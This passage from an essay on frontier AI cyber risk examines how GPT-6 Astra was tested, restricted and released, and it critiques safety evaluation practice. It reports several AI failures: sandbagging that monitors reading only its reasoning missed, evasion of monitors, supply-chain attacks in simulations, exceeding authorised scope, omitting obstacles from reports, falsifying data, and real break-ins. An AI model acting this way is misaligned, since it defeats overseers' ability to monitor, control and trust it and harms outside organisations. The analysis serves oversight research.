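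AI can also help defenders find flaws, such as the 81 serious ones found in Firefox with GPT-6 Cyber. CERT-EU's *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now* argues that organisations can gain "real ground" if they use AI systematically to check their code, test their commercial software and respond to attacks. It describes the contest between attackers and defenders as a race to adopt AI.

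To see why speed matters, suppose hypothetically that attackers need 14 days to turn a newly published patch into an exploit, and a company takes 20 days to install the patch. The company is exposed for six days. If agents cut the attackers' time to one day, the company is exposed for 19 days. If the company can also install patches within a day, it isn't exposed at all. The NCSC now advises organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours.

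Happe and colleagues conclude that attackers gain more in the short term, while the same technology may eventually give more people access to good defences. That seems the most reasonable view. A criminal can start using a new agent the day it comes out, but a hospital has to test a patch before installing it, and some old equipment can't be patched. Large software companies may gain more than attackers fairly soon, because they can repair their own code with the best models, but their customers benefit only when they install the repairs.

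### How long restricted access helps

Restricting the most capable models to trusted users limits the number of attackers only until open-weight models catch up. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking skill, as The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports. The lag was six to ten months for most of 2025.

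The institute estimated how far open-weight models lag behind by comparing release dates of models with similar results. On 70 narrow hacking tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of four months. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.5 from November 2025, a lag of seven months. The institute considers the second result weaker evidence because it comes from fewer test scenarios. The institute also did not tune the set-up to the open-weight models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

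Price also affects the risk of real attacks. A full attempt at a range, using 100 million tokens, cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on the range, but an attacker could make about 71 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus. The models' built-in refusals offered little protection, and the developers of open-weight models can't monitor users or close their accounts.

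OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. If the July estimate still holds, an open-weight model with similar hacking skill should appear between January and April 2027. Haigh, who uses a lag of four to six months, expects one during 2027. The date is uncertain because the lag has changed before. It was also unclear in July whether open-weight models would match the unusually large gains made by Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April.

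A software company can search its code with a restricted model and repair the flaws it finds within a few months. Organisations that need to replace old systems nobody can patch will probably need longer, so they would have to start before an open-weight model matches the restricted one.

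## Deciding what to do with the results

After testing, someone has to decide whether to release the model, restrict it or hold it back. That decision depends on the test results, how well the safeguards work and how much uncertainty is acceptable. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with restrictions 27 days after its first public warning about the model. Several outside groups tested the model, but the company's leaders made the decision.

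### From warning to release

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level of cyber capability in its Astra model. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. Although testing was unfinished, the company paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, tightened its network access, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training.

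On 1 September, OpenAI declared that Astra had met the threshold. By then, Astra had exploited recently published flaws and, in expert-led tests, had broken into a browser and an operating system. The expert-led tests probably mattered most, because they come closest to what the threshold describes.

OpenAI had also strengthened its safeguards. It trained Astra to refuse more requests for help with attacks, and to refuse a wider range of them from accounts it considered risky. New monitors check the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task that seems unauthorised. Users of ChatGPT or Codex may then be able to review the action, but for customers who use the model through their own software, the task stops. OpenAI expected these checks to interrupt some legitimate work, including work by defenders.

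OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September to a limited set of organisations. Paying ChatGPT customers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of testers could use the strongest hacking abilities.

The system card names five outside groups that tested Astra:

| Group | What it tested | A limit on the evidence |
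|---|---|---|
| Irregular | Hacking skill | No public internet access |
| Apollo Research | Deception and sabotage | Three days of testing |
| Gray Swan | Prompt injection, with safeguards on | A fixed set of attacks |
| SecureBio | Biology, with safeguards on and off | Little bearing on cyber risk |
| AI Security Institute (AISI) | Abilities that could help Astra evade monitoring | No tests of Astra working as an agent |

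AISI's results are worrying for a company that relies on reading its model's reasoning. Astra followed instructions about what to write in its reasoning in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its time horizon on maths problems solved without written reasoning was 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 for Sol, though OpenAI reports that contamination may have inflated the figure. AISI also found that up to 80% of the reasoning summaries it needed were missing on long simulated cyber tasks. It drew no conclusion about whether Astra would evade monitors in practice.

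OpenAI says outside testers also tried to jailbreak the model, but the public evidence on Astra's abilities is still more detailed than the evidence on the safeguards meant to make its release acceptable.

Some evidence came too late to affect the decision to release GPT-6 Astra. On 29 September, nearly four weeks after the release, Constantin (2026) reported AISI's improved test in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*. The system card included only the lower attack rate from the earlier version of the test.

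### Pauses, a withheld model and GPT-6.2

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks. It delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, when the new security requirements were in place. It later withheld a model, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says only that the company holds models back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. If so, the problem was the model's propensity to exceed its scope rather than its capability, and a capability threshold would not have caught it.

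GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol followed on 17 November, along with OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). Both models met the Critical level for cybersecurity, and GPT-6.2 Astra also met the High level for self-improvement. According to the passages thezvi quotes, both models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports. They were less resistant to jailbreaks, so OpenAI adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse. GPT-6.2 Astra was also better at evading some monitors.

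OpenAI released both models with more monitoring and stricter access controls. At launch, it planned to offer a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that refuses fewer cyber requests only to people it had separately approved for a programme called Daybreak Red.

thezvi points out that OpenAI's framework has no level above Critical. A model can therefore become much better at hacking without crossing another threshold that would commit the company to stronger safeguards. OpenAI now uses safety cases (structured arguments that a model is safe enough for a given use) and requires a review before a model moves from research to internal use and then to release. These could fill the gap if each review asks whether the safeguards still suit the model's current abilities, rather than whether its rating has changed.

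AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported the Zero Energy results, from tests with safeguards off, two weeks after the launch. OpenAI responded in TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public one has stricter protections. This fairly answers the worry that any customer could repeat the attack, but the protections don't make the model less capable, so the safety of the release depends on them.

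### Acting on proof or on doubt

OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra on 7 August because it could not rule out danger. If it had waited until it could show that Astra was dangerous, development would have continued under the weaker controls for another 25 days.

Developers who wait for proof that a model is dangerous before acting may miss a real danger. A test score is usually a lower bound on what a model can do, since the model may be sandbagging (deliberately underperforming) or have a poor scaffold (the software that lets it use tools and carry out tasks). Requiring proof also gives developers an incentive to run weak tests, which will rarely find it.

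Restricting a model whenever tests leave doubt about a dangerous capability risks false alarms. Testers can almost never rule a capability out completely, so a strict version of this rule would restrict almost every new model. Defenders would lose tools for repairing software, and people might stop taking the warnings seriously.

A simple calculation shows why the better rule depends on the stakes. Suppose safeguards cost C and would prevent harm of size L if the model turns out to be dangerous. If p is the chance that it is dangerous, the safeguards are worth having when

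p × L > C

Suppose, using invented figures, that precautions cost $200 million (C) and would prevent a loss of $5 billion (L). They are worth having if the chance of that loss (p) is above 4%. A company that waited until it was 95% sure of the loss would go without them far too often. The formula's weakness is that nobody knows p or L well, and a developer can easily choose values that favour release.

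OpenAI has applied both rules in the same system card. It treats Astra as High for biology as a precaution, while accepting that laboratory studies may later show otherwise. But it ruled out Critical for biology because Astra scored below the indicative threshold on all four new tests. Those thresholds are weak support for ruling out the more serious danger, because OpenAI calls them preliminary and, for three of the tests, set them partly by surveying 14 outside experts.

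A sensible compromise is to take minor, reversible steps on suspicion, such as pausing some internal work for a few weeks. Steps that are hard to reverse or have serious consequences, such as releasing a model's weights, should require stronger evidence. The developer should also state in advance what evidence would justify lifting a restriction, because otherwise a temporary precaution could last indefinitely.

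### Testing the safeguards

On OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. The share that got through therefore fell from 41% to 8.5%. If an attacker could make ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeded would still be

1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 59%

The system card's jailbreak tests leave out the classifiers that check requests in the real product, so that product should be harder to misuse. But as with prompt injection, one reliable attack can matter more than the average result, because people can share it.

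Refusal rates from different tests are hard to compare. Young and Moody (2026), in *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, reviewed 13 public collections of requests for malicious code, ranging from 100 to 12,662 prompts. None reported a standard measure of how closely judges agreed on what counted as a refusal. Refusal rates also depend on the mix of requests. In Young and Moody's own unpublished tests of 13 coding models, every model refused to explain harmful software more often than it refused to write it, by 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points. A test made up mostly of requests for explanations would therefore make these models look safer than they are as coding agents.

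A refusal rate also doesn't measure capability. Suppose model A refuses 99% of requests for an attack but succeeds half the time when it complies, while model B never refuses and never succeeds. From 1,000 requests, A produces five working attacks and B produces none. If someone removes A's refusals, it produces 500. OpenAI offers trusted users versions of its models that refuse less, so anyone who obtains that access can use capabilities that refusals would otherwise block.

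Monitors need separate tests. When OpenAI told its models to hide their sandbagging on the test of dangerous knowledge, a monitor that read only their reasoning caught less than 11% of Astra's deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of Sol's. But when Astra was told to attack a honeypot, a monitor that also saw its actions caught every successful attack. Unlike a break-in, a deliberate wrong answer may leave no evidence in the log.

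Restricted access works only if the company approves the right people and notices when someone else uses their accounts. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI limits the riskiest tools to approved network addresses, according to Business Today. Outside testers could check such a system by applying under false identities or simulating a stolen account, then measuring how long the company takes to cut off access. Restrictions on users don't control what the model does by itself. In OpenAI's honeypot test, GPT-6 Cyber stayed within bounds in 99.93% of cases, which means it violated them in about one case in 1,400.

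### Who makes the decision

At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and the company's leaders decide. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board can oversee the decision. The advisory group sees an internal report on the safeguards, while the public gets a summary that leaves out details an attacker could use.

A developer can also change its own rules. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The argument for this change is that a company that pauses alone may only let a less careful one take the lead. But companies are most tempted to take shortcuts when the race is close, which is when the pledge would have been most useful.

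Governments sometimes intervene without a specific law. At first, only users approved by the White House could use GPT-5.6, according to thezvi's *GPT-5.6*. OpenAI accepted this as a short-term step but opposed making it the default, because the restriction kept good tools from defenders and others.

The legal duties mostly concern testing and disclosure. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, summarise their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and say how far outside evaluators took part. New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027.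 None of the three laws requires developers to get a regulator's approval before releasing a model.

### Should developers grade their own models?

Developers have good reasons to run many of the tests themselves. They have early versions of the model, versions trained not to refuse, and records of how they trained it. They can also test during development, when an outsider may not know the model exists. They sometimes publish unwelcome results, too. OpenAI, for example, gave Astra its most serious cyber rating and reported that the model had become harder to monitor.

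The case against this approach is that the developer chooses the tests, the thresholds, the effort put into elicitation and the release date, and stands to gain from a favourable result. It can get one without lying, by ending its search for a better scaffold once the score is comfortably low or by treating an ambiguous result as a pass. Outside testers offer only limited protection if they get a few days and the developer decides what they may see.

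Developers should probably keep testing, with outsiders checking the parts that most affect the decision. An independent evaluator should be able to choose some of the tests, read a random sample of the records, try the safeguards as customers will encounter them, and publish its disagreements. It also needs enough time before release, because a warning is much less useful once customers have the model.

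### A checklist for reading a system card

1. Check whether the target matched the real product. Astra's first browser exploit worked on a copy that lacked some of the official release's protections.
2. Look for results on flaws newer than the training data. Astra scored 100% on the original ExploitBench but 39% on recent flaws, under different conditions.
3. Find out how many attempts the agent had. Astra solved nine of Irregular's ten long scenarios at least once, but its average success rate was 59%.
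4. See how the testers counted cheating and refusals. METR's estimates of Sol's time horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how it treated cheating.
5. Make sure compared models ran with the same settings. OpenAI published honeypot rates of both 48% and 55.4% for Sol, apparently at different levels of effort.
6. Look up the number of runs behind a zero. A test of 100 runs would probably have missed Astra's rare falsification of data.
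7. Look for tests of unauthorised behaviour in several settings. Astra never attacked OpenAI's honeypot, but it tried to attack outside software projects in 29% of AISI's simulations.
8. Check how often the model recognised the tests. Apollo considered Astra's low rates of misbehaviour weak evidence for this reason.
9. Ask whether the developer trained the model against the same attacker that tested it. Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks in OpenAI's own prompt-injection test but did worse against Gray Swan's.
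10. Check whether anyone searched the logs for actions outside the test. Anthropic found three break-ins at real organisations only when it reviewed its past runs.
11. Compare the conclusion with what the company says elsewhere. Anthropic's share filing treated its self-improvement threshold as met a day after the release of Mythos 5.2, whose system card had not.
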